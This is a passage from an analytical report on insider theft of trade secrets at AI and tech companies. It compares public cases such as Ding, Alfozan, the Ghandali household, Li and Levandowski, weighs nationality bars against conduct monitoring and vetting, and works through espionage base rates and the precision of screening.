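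The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus on October 19. It acted under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft, and its finding covers only theft on or after January 5, 2023, which excludes the uploads from the summer of 2022. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake in the company. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors had said that Ding signed an agreement on November 20, 2023, granting a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan, though the agreement does not prove that the money arrived. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions, saying that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

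The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He remains convicted of seven counts of trade-secret theft unless an appeals court changes the result.

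## Other known cases, and what would have caught them

Ding is one of ten engineers whose cases are public in enough detail to compare. At least three have criminal convictions: Ding, the former Apple engineer Xiaolang Zhang, and Anthony Levandowski, an American who took files from Google shortly before he started a company that Uber bought. For the others, the evidence comes from indictments and lawsuits, and several deny the accusations.

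### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, a Saudi citizen who has held a US green card since 2020, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier.

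The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. It filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors say he also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder unattended in another room. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

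The recording had probably gone on for weeks, so detection was slower than the two days suggest. Prosecutors later said they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. They also found a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

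The earliest warning was in OpenAI's records. Between August 17 and September 16, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room would host that day, according to *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an account of the complaint on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. He also looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, The Indian Express reported. Security cameras recorded him near the conference room at least six times in September, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

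Engineers often look up meeting rooms, so one of these questions would not be suspicious. A month of questions about other people's meetings was more unusual, and the first came 44 days before anyone found the recorder. No monitoring system appears to have raised an alarm. A routine check of the room found the device, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of Financial Times reporting.

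Nobody has established whom the recordings were for. In October the government called Alfozan a danger to national security and said a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with him and was trying to recruit him for an AI venture, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His lawyers answered that his wife had to leave by that date under immigration rules and that he was about to start parental leave. They described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

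The government's position had softened by late November. Hindustan Times reported that prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On November 24 Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Possessing such material does not by itself prove theft.

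The October 27 indictment charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). He pleaded not guilty and faces a maximum of five years in prison. The court has set the trial for January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for more time.

Neither nationality rule would have kept Alfozan out. Vetting his foreign ties could have shown OpenAI that he had traveled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years and had hosted a round table in San Francisco that the Saudi communications minister attended.

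But the tiered vetting that Just Security proposes would probably have skipped him, because he worked on products. His job gave him no access to the executives' conversations, which he allegedly got by leaving a device in a room he wasn't supposed to use. A rule requiring every employee to report job approaches from foreign officials would have covered him, but it would have helped only if he had obeyed it.

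### A family of chip engineers and a trip to Iran

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers who lived together in San Jose. Samaneh Ghandali, who worked at Google, was born an Iranian national and became a US citizen in about 2018. Her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, got a green card in about 2019. Her sister, Soroor Ghandali, was an Iranian citizen on a student visa who interned at Google in 2022. All three have pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV's *3 Iranian Techies Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From US Companies*.

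The alleged secrets concern the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones, particularly its security and cryptography. They also include training materials about the part of the chip that runs machine learning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, the sisters sent files to a foreign-based messaging app, in channels named after members of the household. Copies then appeared on personal devices and on Khosravi's and Soroor's work laptops from two other chip companies.

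The trade secrets that prosecutors specifically describe someone opening in Iran belonged to Khosravi's employer, which makes Snapdragon processors. News reports have often simplified the case by saying that the three sent Google's secrets to Iran. The charges are conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction, none of which requires proof that a foreign government benefited.

Samaneh's uploads allegedly began in August 2021. Google's data-loss software logged transfers to the messaging app, but the company does not seem to have acted on them for almost two years.

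Google's first alert about the household came in June 2022, when its systems detected that her sister, Soroor, had copied internal files to a USB drive at the end of her internship. Soroor signed an affidavit saying she had deleted everything and sent nothing to anyone outside the company. Prosecutors say she had sent more than 35 files to the messaging app since March. An investigator who searched the logs from those three months could have found the transfers, and might then have asked who else was using the same app.

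Samaneh allegedly continued for another 13 months. Google's systems flagged her in July 2023, by which time she had sent more than 300 files. An investigator interviewed her, and Google revoked her access. On August 18 she signed an affidavit saying she had shared nothing. Prosecutors say that on the same day someone used a household laptop to look up ways to delete the messaging app's records and how long phone companies keep messages. Google dismissed her in September.

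The household then allegedly switched to photographing Khosravi's work screen, which would leave no record of a file transfer. The pictures were taken on Samaneh's phone from August 23, including about 24 on the evening of December 6, and the couple flew to Iran the next day. While they were there, at least 19 of the pictures were opened on one of her laptops, and Khosravi opened or downloaded more secrets. His employer banned company business in Iran and recorded the internet addresses employees logged in from. If he logged in from Iran, the company had a clear warning, but prosecutors have not said how he reached the files.

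In March 2024 the FBI searched the home and found more than 800 photographs of screens on one laptop. Samaneh started at a third chip company two months later. Khosravi kept his job until August 2025. The indictment doesn't indicate what either employer knew. A company can dismiss someone for taking files without the next employer hearing about it, and a background check that confirms degrees and dates of employment won't reveal the reason for the dismissal.

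Of the three, a bar on foreign persons would have kept out only Soroor, the intern accused of sending about 35 files. It would have admitted the engineer accused of sending more than 300. Vetting could have found closer links to Iran. NDTV reported that the sisters' father had run an Iranian teachers' investment fund and reportedly had ties to the government. Khosravi had been a lieutenant in the Iranian army, which is a weaker link than it may seem because Iran conscripts most men. Prosecutors have not tied either fact to the alleged thefts.

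### An engineer leaving xAI for OpenAI

Xuechen Li is a Chinese citizen who says he is a permanent resident of Canada. He joined xAI in California in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked across all its technology. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled on July 25, 2025. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. Three days later he resigned to join OpenAI.

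xAI discovered the copying in a routine security review after he left, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. On August 14 and 15 he met the company's lawyers with his own criminal lawyer present. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported xAI's claim that he admitted the theft in writing. If xAI's account is right, it took the company at most three weeks to catch him, but the files had already left. Blocking uploads from work laptops to unapproved storage might have stopped them, since the timing mattered less than the destination.

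OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li and said he never worked there, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back* (2025). xAI also accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of taking code. OpenAI answered that he had deleted any downloads before joining. xAI sued OpenAI separately, and on June 15, 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her decision did not settle the claims against Li.

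A bar on Chinese nationals would have excluded Li. But xAI stresses the benefit to an American company in the same region, and mentions foreign entities only as others who could use the data. Vetting his ties abroad would not have found a plan to change jobs in California.

### Apple's car project

Between 2018 and 2023, federal prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets from Apple's self-driving car project. Press reports generally described them as Chinese nationals. Apple had already limited access to the project. Of about 135,000 employees, roughly 5,000 knew about it and 2,700 could use its databases. All three men needed that access for their work.

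After paternity leave and a trip to China, Xiaolang Zhang told his supervisor at Apple in April 2018 that he was resigning. He said he wanted to be near his sick mother and planned to work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called security. Logs showed a surge in his activity over the previous few days, and video showed him on campus during his leave, carrying out equipment. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received a 120-day prison sentence in 2024.

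In January 2019 a colleague reported that Jizhong Chen was taking photographs in the project's work area. That report, rather than software, prompted Apple to investigate. According to the charges, which are allegations, Apple found that he had backed up more than 2,000 files to a personal drive. He had applied for a job at a Chinese self-driving company.

Weibao Wang left Apple in April 2018. Prosecutors say he had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company more than four months earlier without telling Apple. After his last day, Apple reviewed its access logs and found he had opened large amounts of project data shortly before leaving. Agents searched his home that June, and he flew to China the same night. Prosecutors announced charges against him in 2023 but cannot try him while he stays in China.

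These cases are the strongest evidence in the group for a bar on Chinese nationals, because each man had taken or was seeking work with a Chinese company or its subsidiary. They are weaker evidence for the argument about coercion, because prosecutors charged the men with trade-secret theft rather than economic espionage and described them as engineers changing jobs, not as people acting under threat.

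### Anthony Levandowski

Levandowski helped build Google's self-driving cars. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files from a design server, according to Waymo, the company that Google's car project became. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought in August 2016.

That December a parts supplier copied a Waymo employee on an email, apparently by mistake. The attached drawing of an Uber circuit board closely resembled Waymo's design. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, and they settled a year later for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one in 2020, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving it.

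Google's logs had recorded the downloads at the time. Asking about his citizenship or foreign ties would have revealed nothing relevant, because the beneficiaries were his own American start-up and later Uber. If Google had checked his last weeks of activity when he resigned, it would have had a good chance of finding the downloads 11 months before the stray email.

### Newer accusations

Apple has also accused OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain Apple's trade secrets. In October 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken," according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The order is not a finding that OpenAI has any of those secrets.

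In a novel insider trading case, prosecutors accuse another former Google engineer of using the company's confidential information to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. His lawyers were considering several defenses in July 2026. Someone may be able to bet on a secret just by reading it, so if he copied nothing, software that watches for outgoing files would miss him. Access logs might still show him opening documents unrelated to his job.

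### How each approach would have done

The table covers the ten individual engineers but not these two newer disputes. "Would have excluded" means the rule, applied at hiring, would have kept the person out of the job. "Did detect" means monitoring or a log review gave the employer its first warning. "Could have detected" means there was something to find, but the approach did not find it first. In the last column, "could have detected" refers to a foreign connection relevant to the accusation, which would not by itself have proved theft.

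| Person and employer | Standing | Bar on PRC nationals | Bar on all foreign persons | Conduct monitoring | Ties vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted of theft, under appeal | Would have excluded | Would have excluded in 2019; no after his 2021 green card | Did detect, after 18 months | Could have detected, late |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged with interception | No | No | Could have detected | Could have detected |
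| Samaneh Ghandali, Google | Charged | No | No | Did detect, after 23 months | Could have detected |
| Soroor Ghandali, Google | Charged | No | Would have excluded | Did detect, after 3 months | Could have detected |
| Mohammadjavad Khosravi, Snapdragon maker | Charged | No | No | Could have detected | Could have detected |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Sued by xAI | Would have excluded | Would have excluded | Did detect, within 3 weeks | No |
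| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Pleaded guilty | Would have excluded | Would have excluded, unless he had a green card | Could have detected | Could have detected, if he disclosed job talks |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Charged | Would have excluded | Would have excluded, unless he had a green card | Could have detected | Could have detected, if he disclosed job talks |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | Charged, in China | Would have excluded | Would have excluded, unless he had a green card | Did detect, after he left | Could have detected, if he disclosed the job |
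| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Pleaded guilty, pardoned | No | No | Could have detected | No |

OpenAI's cameras helped identify Alfozan, but his case counts as "could have detected" because a search of the room came first. Zhang's case counts the same way because his supervisor became suspicious before anyone checked the logs.

A bar on Chinese nationals would have excluded five of the ten, which is more than its critics might expect. Exclusion also works before the theft, whereas every actual detection came after files had left. But the table includes only people who stole or are accused of stealing, so it leaves out the honest employees whom the same rule would have turned away. The table also depends on which cases came to light, a bias that a later section examines. The broader bar on foreign persons adds only Soroor Ghandali, and it still misses both the Saudi and the Iranian-born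 green-card holders.

The conduct monitoring column has no "no" entries, partly because "could have detected" is a loose standard that any theft leaving a log entry meets in hindsight. Five actual detections out of ten is the more useful figure, and one of those five was the December 2023 alert that Google cleared after Ding lied.

### Who gained, who noticed and how soon

Of the ten, Ding and Levandowski started companies, and Li, Zhang, Chen and Wang had accepted or were seeking jobs elsewhere. In four of those six cases, the company was Chinese or had a Chinese parent. The files from the Ghandali household reached laptops belonging to two rival chip companies, but prosecutors have not said who profited. Alfozan's purpose is unknown. No court has found that any of the ten stole for a foreign government.

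A person or an accident provided the decisive warning in four cases. Someone told Google about Ding's presentation in Beijing, a supervisor doubted Zhang's story, a colleague saw Chen taking photographs, and a supplier sent an email to the wrong person. A check of the room uncovered Alfozan's recorder. Companies that relied only on software would have missed much of this evidence. Making it easy to report a colleague's conduct costs little, although reports based on a colleague's accent or travel would reintroduce nationality screening.

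Monitoring worked fastest on people who were leaving. Apple had Zhang's records within days of his resignation, and xAI identified Li in about three weeks. Levandowski was an exception, since a year passed between the downloads and the email. The longest thefts were by employees who stayed. Ding had 18 months before Google's first alert, and Samaneh Ghandali allegedly had 23.

Her alleged total averages about 13 files a month, which would barely stand out in a daily count. The destination was much more unusual, since few engineers have a business reason to send chip designs to a foreign messaging app. The company could have blocked the transfers or flagged the first one. Google's systems detected her sister's USB drive before any known alert about the app, which suggests that they were set up to treat the drive as the more serious risk.

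Google also relied heavily on promises. Between June 2022 and December 2023, it obtained signed statements from Soroor Ghandali, Samaneh Ghandali and Ding, and prosecutors say all three were false. Google cut off Samaneh's access before she signed, but four months after her affidavit, it let Ding keep his access.

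## What the records show about who steals and who is approached

A bar on Chinese nationals would have excluded five of the ten engineers in those cases. The ten cases bear only on what share of known thieves come from China. People also use figures like this to judge what share of people from China steal and how much more likely they are to steal than everyone else, but those questions require a count of the people who could have stolen and didn't. In April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks asked AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, but no company appears to have published a number.

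The closest substitute covers the whole United States. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study from the libertarian Cato Institute, lists 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies on American soil from 1990 through 2019. The list includes each person's birthplace, so it can be used to answer all three questions.

Nowrasteh defined spying broadly. The list includes people convicted of espionage or related crimes, people awaiting trial and suspects who fled. It covers theft from companies as well as from the government, but leaves out hackers working from abroad and people who face only a civil lawsuit, such as the former xAI engineer Xuechen Li. More than half of the people listed, 815, broke arms export law. Of those cases, 281 involved arms sent to people in Mexico, probably drug cartels, and have little to do with stealing an AI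 model.

### One data set, three answers

Of the 1,485 people, 184 (12.4 percent) were born in China. To find how common spying was among people from China, Nowrasteh added up the China-born residents and visitors over the 30 years and divided by 184, which gives one identified spy a year for every 403,589 people. The rate for people born in the United States is one for every 13.1 million.

People born in China were about 18 times as likely as everyone else to be identified as spies, based on Nowrasteh's rates. Those rates imply about 9.62 billion person-years in total, including about 74 million for people born in China. The other 1,301 spies came from the remaining 9.54 billion, a rate of one in 7.3 million a year.

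The table repeats the calculation without the arms-export cases, and then for commercial cases alone, which still include some breaches of trade embargoes.

| Cases counted | Born in China | Share of spies | Yearly rate, born in China | Yearly rate, everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,485 | 184 | 12.4% | 1 in 404,000 | 1 in 7.3 million | 18 |
| 670, without arms exports | 121 | 18.1% | 1 in 614,000 | 1 in 17.4 million | 28 |
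| 396 commercial, without arms exports | 85 | 21.5% | 1 in 874,000 | 1 in 30.7 million | 35 |

As the definition narrows, the ratio almost doubles, while the chance that any one Chinese-born person is an identified spy falls by more than half. Someone who wants restrictions can correctly quote the ratio of 35, and an opponent can correctly quote the chance of one in 874,000.

Nowrasteh concluded that the danger did not justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, but he supported continuing to exclude individuals who pose a threat. He was weighing costs to the whole country, so his conclusion doesn't settle who should handle a company's raw model weights.

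### Why the ratio does not carry over to an AI company

The ratio compares people born in China with the entire population, including children, retirees and workers without access to trade secrets, but an AI company is choosing among engineers. Chinese-born residents work in research and engineering more often than most Americans, so a larger share of them have access to trade secrets. Nowrasteh did not measure access, but if Chinese-born residents were, hypothetically, five times as likely as others to hold a job with access to secrets, the commercial ratio of 35 would fall to 7 among people with access.

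Other figures in the study suggest that access matters. The government gives security clearances almost entirely to citizens, and people born in the United States made up 51 percent of those who spied on it, excluding arms export cases. They made up 40 percent in commercial cases, where foreign citizens can more easily get the relevant jobs. People born in Taiwan, which Beijing threatens, were 12.5 times as common among the spies as in the population, compared with 16 times for people born in China. Access can't be the whole explanation, though, since about half of the Taiwanese-born spies were working for China.

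But Nowrasteh's method also understates how common spying was among foreign-born people who lived in the country. It counts each temporary visitor's arrival as a year's presence, so a tourist on a two-week trip counts as much as an engineer who stays all year.

The figure of 16 is close to a likelihood ratio, but it cannot hold at a company with many Chinese-born staff. If a fifth of honest employees were born in China, then even if every insider was born there, a Chinese birthplace would be only five times as common among insiders as among honest employees. This limit falls as the Chinese-born share of staff rises, so a Chinese birthplace can provide less evidence about any one employee.

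Rankings of countries need similar care. In Nowrasteh's list of the most overrepresented birthplaces, China came 13th and Iran came seventh, at 54 times its share. Gambia ranked above Iran, at 65 times its share, probably because of one or two cases among a small number of residents.

### Birthplace, citizenship and ancestry

The share of China's spies who are Chinese is often confused with these figures. Nowrasteh counted 276 people who spied for China, of whom 171, or 62 percent, were born there. The study's text also gives 66.7 percent, but that figure wrongly includes 13 Chinese-born people who spied for someone else. Sixty-five of the 276 were born in the United States, and 58 of those were white. Screening out everyone born in China would have missed 105 of the 276.

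The 62 percent may be too high because of how Nowrasteh assigned beneficiaries. Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their home countries unless the evidence pointed elsewhere, and named China as the beneficiary whenever a thief used the secrets to start a company there. By that rule, Linwei Ding would count as a spy for China, although a judge has acquitted him of economic espionage. Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's files to his own American start-up, would count as acting for personal gain.

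CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where it could identify the people responsible, 49 percent of incidents involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and 10 percent involved others, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. That last share is much lower than Nowrasteh's partly because 46 percent of the incidents were hacking, which screening employees would do little to prevent.

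CSIS also says that nationality, not ethnicity, predicts espionage. It reasons that Chinese nationals in the United States often plan to go home or have close relatives in China, while Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, likewise concluded that nationality is the key variable. CSIS's list cannot establish this by itself, because it includes only Chinese espionage incidents and has no comparison group.

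Nowrasteh's data support the point about ancestry. Five of the 583 American-born spies, or 0.9 percent, had Chinese ancestry, slightly below the 1.1 percent of the population who are American-born and ethnically Chinese. But the study sorts people by birthplace, so an engineer who left China as a child and became a US citizen counts as Chinese-born, and the study cannot show that citizenship predicts spying once birthplace is known. A company could ask directly about the reasons CSIS gives, which are family in China and plans to return.

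Since the 1980s, the Defense Department's personnel-security research center, PERSEREC, has studied Americans who spied. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, analyzed the 173 people in its database for 1947 to 2007, mostly using public sources. Nowrasteh drew on a later report that extended the series to 2015. Because the database contains only American citizens, it can't show whether they are more or less dangerous than foreigners. It does show that the government's vetting, which is more intrusive than any private employer's, has repeatedly failed to stop citizens from spying.

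### How a theft gets into the records

All of these lists contain only people who were caught. Nowrasteh suggests that many Chinese commercial spies are amateurs who know their scientific field but not how to steal, and are therefore easier to catch than trained agents. Prosecutors may also ignore spies from friendly countries. They rarely charged people who spied for Israel in the mid-1990s, although the government believed such spying was significant.

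The authorities identified 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Investigators' priorities changed during that time, and the increase could reflect more theft, more Chinese immigrants, more investigators looking for Chinese spies, or all three.

The records mostly leave out civil cases. CSIS excludes more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits that American companies have brought against Chinese entities. Nowrasteh excludes civil suits against individuals, where disputes over engineers who move between American companies often end up. A data set built from criminal cases may therefore miss many thefts that had no foreign connection.

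*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018) examined a random sample of 136 cases, with 187 defendants, charged between 1997 and 2015 under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law covering economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, grouped the defendants by name to test whether prosecutors treated them differently once they had been accused. As many as one in five Asian defendants may have been innocent, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. Kim warned that the pattern might have causes besides bias, and that people of Asian descent might also commit more of these crimes.

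*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021) extended the work to every case from 1996 to 2020, covering 276 defendants in 190 cases. (Nowrasteh's count of spies for China is also 276, by coincidence.) According to the Committee of 100, the Chinese-American organization that published the study, defendants with Chinese and other Asian names received jail terms twice as long as those with Western names, and the Justice Department was much more likely to publicize their cases. MIT Technology Review reported that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing for China, far below the figures officials had used to justify the China Initiative.

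Mulvenon argued that Kim's work had serious flaws in method and evidence. Gorski and Toomey (2021), in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, thought Kim's work understated the problem because it left out the many people of Asian descent charged under other laws. Lewis (2021), in *Commentary on Andrew Chongseh Kim's "Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act cases"*, stressed that much remains unknown about the threat and the government's response. Kim's data concern defendants, so they cannot show how often people of any nationality steal.

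*Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) applied a different test to cases from November 1996 to June 2021. If prosecutors require equally strong evidence against everyone, borderline cases should fail about as often for one group as for another. A higher failure rate for one group probably means prosecutors have accepted weaker evidence against its members. *Red Scare?* found that judges and juries were more likely to clear defendants with Chinese names, who were also found guilty on fewer counts. Share prices of the companies that had allegedly lost secrets also reacted much less when the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI. Investors may have thought those thefts were less damaging or less likely to be real.

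A failed case does not prove innocence. American prosecutors often cannot get witnesses or bank records from China, so some real thefts could be harder to prove. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if prosecutors had charged people with Chinese names on thinner evidence.

### What became of the China Initiative cases

The Justice Department's China Initiative illustrates these problems. Nowrasteh found 30 people prosecuted under it by the end of 2019 who had spied while in the United States. Twenty-one were born in China, four in Taiwan, one in Hong Kong and four in the United States. Only 12 of the 30 were charged mainly with economic espionage or trade-secret conspiracy. Others faced charges such as smuggling, visa fraud or acting as a foreign agent.

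Three MIT Technology Review reporters later compiled their own database from Justice Department announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. Many of the cases concerned academics' disclosures, such as unreported grants, rather than theft, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how many engineers steal.

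Many of the best-known academic cases failed. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. The jury deadlocked, and a judge later acquitted him. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen of MIT of failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications, but a federal court dismissed all charges on January 20, 2022 (Yu, 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*). The case against Feng Tao of the University of Kansas also failed, Freedom House reports, while Charles Lieber's conviction was one of the initiative's notable successes.

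### How much the biases could change the ratio

Wrongful charges alone would not remove the gap in Nowrasteh's data, because the study counts convictions, pending cases and fugitives, and so already excludes most failed prosecutions. Even if it included them and Kim's upper estimates of innocence applied, removing a fifth of the Chinese-born and 11 percent of everyone else would lower the commercial ratio only from 35 to about 32.

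Unequal scrutiny could matter much more. If investigators were twice as likely to catch a Chinese-born thief as any other thief, the true ratio would be half the recorded one. Together with the hypothetical fivefold difference in access, that would reduce 35 to about 3.5. If they were seven times as likely, the difference would disappear. Nobody knows the real values, so the records are consistent with a Chinese-born engineer being several times as likely as a colleague to steal, and also with no difference.

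The cases may also be too old to be a good guide to theft at AI companies. CSIS's list includes secrets about paint, pesticides, rice seeds and locomotives, and Nowrasteh's data end in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Using a stolen chemical process usually takes a factory and a business plan, which favors entrepreneurs. Running stolen model weights takes only chips, so foreign intelligence services may account for a larger share of future thefts than of past ones.

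### Newer counts

Figures from 2025 and 2026 closely follow the effort that goes into finding spies. Ynet's *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* cites a February 2025 House committee count of more than 60 major Chinese espionage cases in four years. The White House says counterintelligence arrests rose 42 percent in 2025, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*. Neither figure includes the number of people who could have spied, so neither gives a rate.

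Enforcement may also be weakening in places. A federal strike force against technology theft had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, and the Trump administration later disbanded it, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published on December 2. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Fewer prosecutions next year would therefore not necessarily mean less theft.

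The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defense contractors, identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. Roughly 13% of reports led to an identified attempt, up from 8%. Foreign services may have become more active, or contractors may have stopped sending in weak reports.

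### Whom recruiters approach

US officials have long said that Chinese intelligence focuses on people of Chinese ancestry, as Grassley and Banks did. John Demers, who led the Justice Department's national security division, described a persistent effort to recruit American-born people of Chinese descent.

Nowrasteh's data are consistent with recruiters approaching Chinese Americans more often, even though the data include only five Chinese-American spies. Of the 65 American-born people who spied for China, four, or 6 percent, had Chinese ancestry, more than five times the Chinese-American share of the population. But that is four people in 30 years, compared with 58 white Americans, and a company that treated Chinese-American staff as suspects on this basis would almost always be watching the wrong people.

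A person can be a recruiter's target without being willing to spy. If Chinese officials approach thousands of people and nearly all refuse, the refusals do not appear in criminal records. Heavy targeting combined with few spies would be a sign of loyalty, and a good reason for a company to make it easy for Lin Yue, the hypothetical engineer with a mother in Chengdu, to report an approach without risking her job.

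Recruiters also approach people with no obvious foreign connection. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman had approached him at a New York gym earlier in 2026. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up and, Key4biz adds, to share his interest in climbing. He turned down a dinner invitation but met her again near his hotel the next day. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. Someone had apparently studied his hometown and hobbies. IANS's account does not identify a country behind the approach.

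A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or seduction to obtain secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. Many targeted the AI division, according to Key4biz. Neither summary of the investigation gives a starting number, so the increase could be a few cases or dozens. All three leading companies have told staff to watch for spies, so employees may also be reporting encounters they would once have ignored.

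The Times found that the threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company, on the Russian government's instructions. Investigators believe the aim was to frighten the company's staff over its support for Ukraine. If so, she was targeted because of where she worked, whatever her background. Marriage is a much older method. Ynet retells a former intelligence officer's account of a Russian woman who allegedly married an American aerospace engineer while gathering intelligence.

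In response to the honey traps, some companies have discussed whether to stop sending single male employees to conferences abroad, according to IANS. That would be another rule based on group membership, and it would burden the people being targeted. It would not have helped the Google engineer, who was approached in New York. That case reached the security team because the engineer became suspicious.

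## How rare insiders turn most alarms into false ones

The public records don't establish whether a Chinese-born engineer is more likely to steal than a colleague, or by how much. Even if a company knew that the difference was large, nearly everyone it flagged by nationality would be honest, because insiders who steal are so rare. Most alarms from a good detector based on conduct would also be false, but there would be far fewer of them.

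The company in the earlier example has 5,000 staff, five of whom are insiders. Suppose all five will try to steal from it this year, and three of them are among the 750 employees who are citizens of a foreign country, C. The risk is then 0.4 percent for a citizen of C and about 0.05 percent for anyone else, a ratio of 8.5. This ratio is generous to supporters of nationality rules, because the recorded ratio for Chinese-born commercial spies fell to between 3.5 and 7 after hypothetical allowances for access and unequal scrutiny.

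### From the base rate to precision

Precision, the share of flagged people who are insiders, depends on the base rate (b), the sensitivity (s) and the false-positive rate (f):

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all staff who are insiders and are flagged by the screen. The denominator is that share plus the share of all staff who are honest but flagged anyway.

If the company flags all 750 citizens of C, it catches three of the five insiders, a sensitivity of 60 percent. It also flags 747 of the 4,995 honest staff, a false-positive rate of 15 percent. The precision is 3 out of 750, or 0.4 percent.

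Suppose the company also has a conduct detector that does as well each year as the screen in the earlier example. It flags four insiders and about 50 honest people, so its precision is about 7 percent.

The same calculation is quicker in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

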